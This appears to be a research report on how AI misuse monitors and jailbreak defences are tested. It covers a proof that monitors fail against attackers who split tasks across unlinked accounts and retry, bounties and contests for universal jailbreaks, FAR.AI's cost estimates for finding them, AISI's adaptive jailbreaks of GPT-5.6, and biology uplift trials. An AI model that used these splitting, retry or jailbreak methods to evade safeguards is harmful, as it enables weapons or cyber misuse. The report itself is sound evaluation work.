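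Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for any monitor, regardless of its computing power or how well it interprets each request. Reading the draft replies, as TurnGate does, doesn't help because the replies would be the same too. The monitor lacks information about who later combines the answers, because that happens outside the service.

The proof doesn't establish how often innocent orders match this pattern. If strangers rarely ordered those chapters in the same week, the office could refuse the third order and seldom be wrong. The number of honest customers it would have to refuse therefore depends on how many want the same chapters and whether anything in the order book distinguishes them from the attacker.

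Take the case in which nothing does, and let *c* be the number of benign requests for an operation for every attack request. A monitor that blocks the attacker's request with probability *r* must block each of the others with the same probability, so it blocks *cr* benign requests on average. Stopping one operation is enough to stop a task, and the cheapest choice is the one with the smallest *c*. Let *D* be the sum of these smallest values over all tasks, and *B* the number of benign requests the monitor can afford to block. The best it can achieve on its least protected task is then an attack success rate of

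max{0, 1 − *B*/*D*}.

For the 91 tasks, *D* is 1,998. If the monitor blocks 1% of the 11,393 matched benign requests, *B* is about 114, so the attack success rate is at least 94%. To bring that rate to zero, the monitor would have to block 17.5% of those requests.

Monitoring is easier if honest users return under the same accounts while the attacker always uses new ones, because the monitor can then serve returning accounts and refuse new ones. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, an ideal monitor stopped every attack while blocking only 0.8% of matched benign requests. The people it blocks are new customers, so a service that gains many of them every day would block a larger share.

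### What happens when the attacker tries again

That favourable setting depends on the attacker giving up after one refusal. With the cap at 1%, the attack success rate against the ideal monitor rises from zero to 37% if the attacker gets two tries at each operation, and to 92% with sixteen. In a setting that suited them, two of the monitors that a service could run held attack success to 9% and 0% on the first try, but a single retry raised both figures to about 99%.

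An attacker can also learn from refusals. Sun and colleagues simulated 3,072 settings in which the monitor had exact information about what each request was for. An attacker who stuck to one approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. The median rose to 99.4% for an attacker who adjusted, knowing only whether each earlier request had been allowed or blocked. The monitor gets no comparable feedback. Blocking a request doesn't reveal whether it came from an attacker or a student with a legitimate purpose, so the monitor has no basis for choosing which blocks to repeat.

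In theory, the effect of retries depends on what counts as a false block. The 1% cap applies to requests, so a monitor that refuses an honest user's repeated requests reaches the cap quickly. If the cap applied instead to honest users who never get their answer, the formula for the ideal monitor would give the same attack success rate for any number of retries. A service might reasonably choose that measure, but it would do little for the two real monitors, which failed because the second request got through.

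### Where the result applies

Sun and colleagues' result depends on the attacker having identities that the service can't link and being able to retry easily. Real attackers don't always have both advantages. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic found the operators' accounts through their sustained activity, though only after the campaign had begun. A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account can work well against an attacker who stays on one account. But Sun and colleagues' policy of this kind stopped nothing when the attacker used a new identity for every request, even though the policy had exact knowledge of operations.

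A monitor's performance also depends on how often honest users request the same pieces as attackers. When Sun and colleagues reduced the traffic to one matched benign request per attack request, the judge with the running summary held attackers' first-try success to 40% within both caps, but success rose to 84% after five tries. An operation that only a few specialists request might be closer to this case than to the main experiment. There is no public data on how often honest users want such pieces or how often people pool answers from separate accounts, so nobody outside the large developers can say which case is more typical.

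The high success rates also apply only to tasks that passed screening, which removed nearly half of the 491 tasks because the answers, or the program assembled from them, didn't work. The remaining tasks are synthetic programming tasks, and the main measure counts an attack as successful once the service has released every piece. If one part of a task is something no honest user would ask for, a filter on single requests can refuse that part, and the argument doesn't apply.

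### Ways out, and who pays for them

A service can avoid the result by getting information that the requests don't contain, or by limiting what people can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues name several ways to do this and note that all have drawbacks.

The most direct way to connect one person's accounts is to verify identities reliably, for example by checking documents. If three accounts turn out to belong to one customer, the monitor can assess their requests together. But the service then holds a record that ties named people to everything they have asked, including questions about their health or their employer. People who lack the right documents or can't safely give their names lose access. A credential that proves someone is a single person without revealing who they are would protect privacy better, though attackers could still borrow or buy other people's credentials.

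A service can also make new accounts harder to exploit by charging a fee, imposing a waiting period or setting low limits for newcomers. These measures make each retry harder and require less personal information, but they most affect students and people in poorer countries. They also may not stop a serious attacker. At $20 an account, spreading a four-part task across four accounts costs $80, and the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can have nearly $30,000.

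Scoped authorization limits certain kinds of help to approved users with an approved purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict some cyber functions this way. It works best when the honest users are few and easy to identify, such as a hospital's security staff. Independent researchers and beginners find it harder to prove that they qualify, and someone has to read the applications. An approved user can also misuse the access or have their account stolen.

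Finally, the service can keep control of how people use the answers. It might keep the code it writes in a closed environment, run it there, and return only the results, which makes it harder to combine pieces elsewhere. Customers would then have to work where the provider can see what they do, and many companies would refuse. The method also does little to control information that a person can read and remember.

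### What an evaluation of a monitor should report

Any test of a stateful monitor should include matched benign requests, which are honest requests for the same operations an attacker asks for. Without them, testers can't distinguish a monitor that recognizes attackers from one that refuses a whole subject. On the 11 new groups of tasks, the judge with the running summary cut attack success to 2.5%, but it also blocked 65% of the matched benign requests. A cap on the share of unrelated requests blocked would not have exposed this, because the judge blocked fewer than 0.1% of those.

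Evaluators should report each catch rate with the false-block rate at the same threshold, and specify what the false-block rate is a percentage of. TwinGate's is 0.2% of requests, while TurnGate's is 16.6% of conversations. If a benign conversation has ten requests and false blocks are independent, blocking 0.2% of requests would affect about 2% of conversations.

The evaluator should also set thresholds on data kept out of the final test. Three of Sun and colleagues' eight monitors exceeded the 1% cap on the main test tasks, although their thresholds had met it on the calibration tasks. When Pramod and colleagues fixed thresholds in advance, Gemma 4's share of correctly timed first flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

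A report on a monitor test should state which requests the monitor could link, and why an attacker's requests would be among them. Testing a monitor on whole conversations in effect gives it the links between the pieces. The report should also state what the attacker could do after a block and what it would take to get a new identity. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the attacker's success rate would stay low if they opened a second account.

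The number of attackers in the traffic matters too. Misuse is rare, and a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations hides what this does to a monitor's alarms. If a share *π* of requests belongs to attacks, and the monitor blocks a share *r* of those and a share *f* of all others, then the share of its blocks that hit an attacker is

*πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Suppose a service receives 10 million benign requests a day, of which 100,000 ask for a piece that an attacker could use. Fifty attackers also send four requests each, for a total of 200. At Sun and colleagues' caps, the monitor wrongly blocks 1,000 of those 100,000 requests and 49,500 of the other benign ones. If it also blocks 90% of the attack requests, it makes 180 correct blocks and 50,500 false ones, so about one block in 280 is correct. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each block, the service would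 need more than 500 full-time reviewers.

The 90% is generous, because the monitors in Sun and colleagues' tests blocked attack requests at about the same rate as matched benign ones. Here that rate would be 1%, or two of the 200 attack requests. If the service improved the monitor until it blocked only 0.01% of unrelated requests, false blocks would drop from 50,500 to 1,990 a day, but the monitor would still catch only two attack requests.

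## Bug bounties, jailbreak challenges and automated searches

The attackers in the monitoring tests were mostly programs that followed a method their designers had chosen. Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, partly to find methods their own staff haven't thought of. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who find a specified kind of flaw and report it privately, a practice borrowed from software security. A jailbreak challenge is more like a contest, with levels to clear and usually a deadline. In an automated search, a program generates and tries far more attacks than people could write by hand.

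Most of these exercises look for universal jailbreaks, which let an attacker reuse the same technique each time. One reason, given in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is that serious help with a cyber attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and finding a new jailbreak for each one would be slow and expensive. OpenAI makes a similar argument about biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting, and it worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer of safeguards.

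This reasoning assumes that the model would refuse most of what the attacker asks. It applies much less to an attacker who splits the task into requests that the model accepts, because those requests don't need a jailbreak.

### Prizes for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic ran the best-known early bounty to test its Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters trained using written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that got the model to answer all ten. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the version they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

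In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week as a challenge with eight levels. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them cleared every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

OpenAI's biology bounties, *Bio bug bounty* (for ChatGPT agent) and *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), had nearly the same rules. They offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with a single prompt from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

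OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, requires answers to five questions instead of the earlier ten. It lists no separate prize for using several prompts, although OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial wins. The prompt has to work in the Codex desktop application without triggering moderation. Five questions are a weaker test of universality than ten equally difficult ones. A technique with an independent 50% chance on each question would answer all five about once in 32 tries, but all ten about once in 1,024.

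In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the prize to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or its successor, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 was eligible only until July 27. The announcement doesn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier prize, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI doubled it because jailbreaks had become harder to find or because it wanted more applicants.

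Some contests cover several developers' models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the Arena, a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, among outside testers for both prompt injection and jailbreaks related to biological weapons. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a new version for AI agents would offer $300,000 in prizes. Prompt injection isn't misuse, so readers would learn little about misuse from the total number of successful attacks unless the organizers counted the two kinds of attack separately.

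### FAR.AI's search across four companies' models

A bounty on one company's model doesn't show how that model compares with other companies' models. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13.

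Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 are ways to present the harmful request, 21 are additions that strengthen an attack, 17 change the form of the content, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 ways of presenting a request, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

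The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber attacks. Half are for technical content that is dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and outside experts reviewed these requests. The other half have a more openly harmful purpose.

Sending every combination with every request to all four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts. Timm and colleagues reduced this with three stages, and they recorded results separately for each model and domain:

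1. They tried each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 54, or 75%.

The first stage still took 240,000 prompts. If the grading is accurate, a combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing this stage.

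| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Total | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The red teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert reused the same proven techniques, so the 385 successes aren't 385 separate weaknesses. Expert and random combinations did best in largely the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

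Timm and colleagues also tested three older models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In biology, Grok 4.3 had ten from the expert list and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

They also sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak, ten times each. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Fable 5 with none. Anthropic's service rejected all of these requests before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's service rejected most of the biology and cyber requests before the model could answer, but few of the chemistry requests, which GPT-5.6 Sol usually had to refuse itself. The ranking uses only harmful requests, so a service that refused everything would tie for first place.

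#### How the grading affects the counts

An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful information. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Because the graders missed nearly a quarter of the successes, a jailbreak could work often enough to meet the 75% bar and still fail. If the errors were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, and one that worked every time would score about 76%. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fail.

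The errors can't be spread so evenly, since ten combinations passed in biology against Grok 4.3. Strong jailbreaks probably produce clearer answers, which are easier to grade. Still, the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. The absence of universal biology jailbreaks for these two models is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Filters explain at least part of that absence, because both services rejected more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered.

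The check also gives no estimate of how often the graders miss successes on the best-defended models, because the red team found no real successes among the 200 replies it labelled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the dangerous instructions were correct, so their results show which safeguards fail, but not how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

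#### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63, which implies a total cost of about $3,700. For Gemini, 18 jailbreaks at $278 each imply a total of about $5,000.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who stops at the first success. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails more than half, and tests the rest on about 100 requests. The expected cost is roughly

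price per request × requests per candidate × candidates tried,

with an increase if the successful candidates are near-copies of each other. A search space with one good idea in many versions takes longer to search than one with many different good ideas. By this method, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and leaving out biology.

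Timm and colleagues found the same ranking of models under every setting they tried, but the ranking of domains depends on the method. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok's weakest domain was cyber, at $24 per jailbreak. But under the method that stops at the first success, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had universal jailbreaks, at $206. These estimates are therefore better for comparing models than for comparing domains.

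They also cover only what the companies charge for using the models. An attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would have to build one, and might have to replace banned accounts. The announcement claims that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report doesn't support that claim for universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak needs to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology.

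### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 says nobody should be able to get reliable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks by using a known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques. Developers are meant to achieve this with defences their competitors have already publicly described and deployed. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering requests and replies, training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and testing combinations of attacks.

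Failing this standard is more informative than passing it. A few working combinations are enough to show that a model lacks protection its rivals have. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to many other attacks, and FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure. FAR.AI suggests governments could make the standard a condition of buying a model, which seems reasonable as long as they don't treat a pass as sufficient.

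The standard doesn't test whether an attacker can split a task. Timm and colleagues want filters to consider the conversation history, because harmful intent may be spread over several turns, but they don't ask for a way to connect separate conversations or accounts. They also chose technical requests that are hard to recast as innocent. That makes refusals easier to score, but the collection doesn't represent tasks whose parts look like ordinary work.

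FAR.AI considers attackers who use several models, but mainly those who take the same request from one company to the next until a model complies. Its results are also useful to an evaluator of split tasks, because a capable commercial model whose safeguards an attacker can break for less than $300 belongs in the model pool alongside the open-weight helpers.

### What zero successes rule out

The search found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost per jailbreak is undefined. Timm and colleagues instead calculate how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search finding any.

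If a share *p* of the possible combinations works, the chance that *n* random combinations all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 1,000 independent trials and no successes, *p* is about 0.3%. In a pool of 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

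If 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks, an attacker trying combinations at random would need to try about 333 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues put the cost at $14,200. This is a lower bound because the cost is higher if universal jailbreaks are rarer than 0.3% or don't exist in this pool. The bound is the same for both models and all five domains, so it depends mostly on the size of FAR.AI's search. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many random combinations without success, the bound would be about ten times higher, even with the same safeguards.

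Timm and colleagues write that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but this is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of combinations produce a universal jailbreak, about 26% of attackers would find one within their first 100 combinations, for less than a third of the average cost. If one of them published it, other attackers could use it without doing their own search.

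The 500 expert combinations can't be added to the 1,000 to tighten the bound, because the red teamer didn't choose them at random. Their failure is still useful evidence, because the same list worked so well against Grok and Gemini that it must have contained strong attacks.

None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's first bounty succeeded. By the same calculation, applied to people instead of combinations, up to 1.6% of similar people might still be able to. That would be five or six of the 339 people in the public challenge. The challenge had four winners, which is consistent with this limit, although it used a different system and had different participants.

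A bound of this kind also applies only to the population the evaluator sampled. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of FAR.AI's pool because running an adaptive search for every combination and request would have cost too much. They expect these attacks to be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

### Adaptive attacks on GPT-5.6

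OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 itself, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. It judged the attacks by how many tasks they let the model complete on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark for AI agents in which one task can take hundreds of steps.

With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, Sol completed 10.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure dropped to zero.

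The zero applies to an attack OpenAI already knew about. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests showed that success against known attacks can reveal little about the next one. OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organizations access from June 3, 2026, more than a month before the release, and let them see its monitor's reasoning and its classifiers' labels. OpenAI says it fixed everything they reported before launch.

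AISI had similar access, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI reported that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in each of several rounds, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks that use them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Before launch, OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected that further testing would reveal similar ones.

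This account comes from OpenAI. AISI's blog has a post on the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.5 but none on the safeguards of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how easily its safeguards failed, so the main finding is credible, but no independent source describes how the rounds went or what AISI counted as universal.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a similar case with the previous model, GPT-5.5. AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak.

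AISI's and FAR.AI's findings are compatible. AISI's experts could see why an attempt had failed and adjust the next one, while FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks without that information. FAR.AI also tested Sol after launch, when OpenAI had already worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. Most likely, Sol resists common public techniques well, but experts with inside information can still find ways around its safeguards. Neither result gives a good estimate of how well Sol would resist a skilled attacker who adapts but has no inside information.

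Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 3,000 hours without producing a winner, while AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. The models, safeguards and attackers all differed, and an hour of work by a volunteer isn't equivalent to an hour by a specialist team with access to the monitor. A developer who reports only total hours leaves out much of what determines how hard the test was.

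| Exercise | Target | What counted as success | Participants and effort | Prize | Result | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | Early Constitutional Classifiers | One technique for ten questions | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 | No winner | Method and results |
| Anthropic's challenge, February 2025 | Revised classifiers | Clearing eight levels | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid in total | Four cleared all levels, one with a universal jailbreak | Summary of results |
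| OpenAI's biology bounty, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt for five questions from a clean chat | Vetted applicants | $25,000, then $50,000 | Not in the July announcement | Rules |
| OpenAI's ongoing program, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A universal jailbreak of a set biosafety challenge | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Still running | Rules |
| FAR.AI's search, June–July 2026 | Four companies' models | 75% of a domain's requests | 1,500 fixed combinations | None | 448, 249, 0 and 0 universal jailbreaks | Method and counts, without the working prompts |
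| OpenAI's automated search, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Completing cyber tasks past all safeguards | Over 700,000 chip-hours | None | 10.0% for the best attack, 0% after fixes | Summary |
| AISI's tests, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A universal cyber jailbreak | Several rounds with inside information | None | Jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI's summary |

### What the rules leave out

None of the exercises in the table offers a prize for completing a harmful task with several models. Suppose a participant in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty obtained all five answers by splitting each question into harmless parts, asking them in separate chats, and combining the replies with an open-weight model. That would be a serious finding, but it wouldn't qualify for the $25,000 main prize, which requires one prompt in a clean chat. OpenAI might pay a smaller award at its discretion. A participant who wants the main prize would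 do better to look for a single prompt.

The earlier $10,000 prize for using several prompts came a little closer, because it rewarded people who needed a different approach for each question. But the rules still described those prompts as jailbreaks, so the prize was for getting forbidden answers out of one model.

The narrow rules are reasonable. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for many requests, so it makes sense to pay the most for one. Staff can also verify it easily by sending the prompt themselves. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. A split task would be harder to handle this way. If every reply obeyed the model's rules, OpenAI would have no faulty reply to fix, and part of the attack might have taken place on another company's model.

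A bounty that nobody wins therefore provides almost no evidence about attacks that split tasks. A developer can cite it as evidence that one prompt is unlikely to defeat the safeguards, but it would be a mistake to cite it in a safety case about an attacker with a helper model.

Confidentiality makes the results harder to use, even for the kind of attack they cover. Participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty had to keep all prompts, replies, findings and communications secret, and the new program also requires a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders can't check whether a winning technique still works after the fix or whether OpenAI was right to reject an entry.

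OpenAI withholds some details of its safeguards because they could help attackers, and keeps its scenarios for new biological threats private because the descriptions themselves might be dangerous. The same concerns apply to a working jailbreak and the answers it produces.

The reason for withholding operational details doesn't apply to the number of participants, how many hours they spent, or how many succeeded. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether 200 skilled people failed or only five people took part. FAR.AI published the method and counts from its search but withheld operational details, and it offers an unredacted version to governments, AI developers and established security researchers on request.

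### A bounty for split tasks

An organizer could pay participants for completing a task instead of for finding a jailbreak prompt. The tasks would have to be harmless, because a contest that rewarded people for producing real weapons instructions would create the danger it was meant to measure.

For cyber attacks, the organizer could build a simulated company with invented software and ask for a program that retrieves a marked file. The program would be useless anywhere else. For a field like biology, where the product is mostly information, developers could agree to treat a harmless technical subject, such as restoring antique clocks, as forbidden. They could supply the contest with versions of their models with refusal training and classifiers for that subject. Participants would try to assemble a correct repair plan for an unusual clock, and clockmakers would grade it.

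An independent body should run the contest, because a single developer can authorize attacks only on its own models. It would publish the model pool and the attacker budget in advance. It would also choose tasks that the helper models can't complete and that the target refuses when someone asks for the whole thing.

Participants would submit a method as a program, and the organizer would run it on 40 new tasks. Because the tasks are new, nobody could win by using their own knowledge of clocks or by adjusting how they split a task after seeing its solution. The organizer would also run each model alone, with the same budget and the best method it could find for that model. If the submitted program completed 18 of the 40 tasks with the full pool and the best single model completed seven, the cross-model gain would be 11 tasks, or 27.5 percentage points. The prize could be a fixed amount for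 each task gained. A method that only jailbreaks one model would earn nothing, but existing bounties already pay for that.

A third run without the target model would show how much the target contributed. If the rest of the pool still completed 16 tasks, stricter safeguards on the target could have prevented only two of the 18. If the rest completed none, the target's developer would have a strong reason to look for better account monitoring or access limits.

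The developers could make the contest unwinnable by refusing every question about clocks. To discourage this, the organizer would also send matched benign requests from simulated hobbyists and repairers, and publish the attack results together with the share of benign requests that each service blocked.

After the contest, the organizer would publish the number of teams, their hours and attempts, and the success rate over time. It would share the winning programs privately with the developers and an evaluator such as AISI, because a method for splitting questions about clocks might also work for questions about weapons. A nondisclosure agreement could cover the programs but not the statistics.

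The main weakness is that safeguards on clock-repair requests may not perform like safeguards on weapons requests. Timm and colleagues attribute the best current protection to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and a developer wouldn't spend that long on safeguards for clock repair. Trusted testers could check the difference by running the same known attacks against both. If the attacks succeeded on 5% of weapons requests and 40% of clock requests, the contest would greatly overstate the real risk.

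Even a well-designed contest might end without a winner. If 60 teams entered and none earned a prize, up to 5% of similar teams could still have a method that works.

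## Uplift trials in which people may split the work

A human uplift trial measures what ordinary people can do with AI models, whereas the clock contest would measure what the best program from any team can get out of a pool of models. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI access, give everyone the same task and count how many in each group finish. Uplift is the difference or the ratio between the two groups' success rates.

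A participant who gets a refusal can reword the question, come back to it the next day or ask another company's model, without researchers having to script any of this. Some people split a task because that is how they work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, one participant wrote that a biology question wasn't too difficult "once I broke it down into smaller pieces". Another noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed and looked up the answer elsewhere.

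The drawback is that a participant may fail because a safeguard blocked the answer, because the model gave bad advice or because they ruined a sample. What researchers can learn about safeguards from a trial therefore depends on which groups they compare.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet only. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants the goals but not the methods, and allowed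 unlimited attempts. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
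| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Four people with AI access completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the difference for growing cells comes close (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, and this difference was significant. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

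Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after seeing the results. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same model gives 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the observed ratio is 0.79, because the estimate also uses data from the other tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the success rate for the whole sequence by about 2.7, so an upper limit for one task doesn't necessarily apply to a whole project.

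The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the AI group's rate to roughly 12%.

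#### What the trial shows about safeguards

Participants with AI access could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. Participants could switch between models or use several at once, but the researchers blocked models from other companies, including unrestricted open-weight ones.

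None of the models had its safety classifiers switched on. Hong and colleagues don't report how often the models refused, and since the tasks used harmless materials, the models may seldom have had reason to refuse. Participants faced little or no resistance from safeguards, so the trial can't show whether people would split a task to evade a filter, or whether that would work. No group was limited to one model, so the trial also can't show what a second model adds.

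The trial does give some idea of how much help safeguards could have prevented. If novices finish no more often with unfiltered models than with the internet, a filter can't have much effect on how many finish. But the interval for the core sequence is still consistent with AI more than doubling the completion rate. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make this work easy for novices, but it isn't evidence that the models' safeguards were strong.

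### Novices answering questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based (*in silico*) biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, each did longer coding and design tasks either with AI or without it. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

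Participants with AI access could freely use several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added partway through. Zhang and colleagues meant the study to reflect attackers who combine models, and they cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's work on that threat. Unlike the laboratory trial, this study left safeguards in place.

AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in the two groups. The odds are successes divided by failures.

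Novices with AI scored higher than people without it on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, they averaged 27.7%, against 5.1% for people without AI and 22.2% for experts who couldn't use AI. They beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. That comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for most of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30.

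The exception was a long virology task on which people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it (53.4% against 58.2%). Everyone had received the key research paper, so there was less for a model to find. The instructions to participants also left out a section by accident.

#### Obtaining information despite safeguards

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI access "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite safeguards. This claim is stronger than the data support. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested topics included getting stuck and unhelpful answers, but not safeguards or refusals. An AI model then labelled these notes, and one label was for describing a struggle with safety filters. The 89.6% are the participants whose notes didn't get that label, so they include anyone who met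 a refusal but didn't mention it.

It is also unclear how many people the figure is based on. The published percentages for the AI condition fit a group of 77, of whom eight received the label, but the study had only 57 participants in total. Another label, for refusals by a model, applied to 24.7% of people in the AI condition and 22.1% of those in the other condition. The second group had no model, so the label must also cover something other than refusals.

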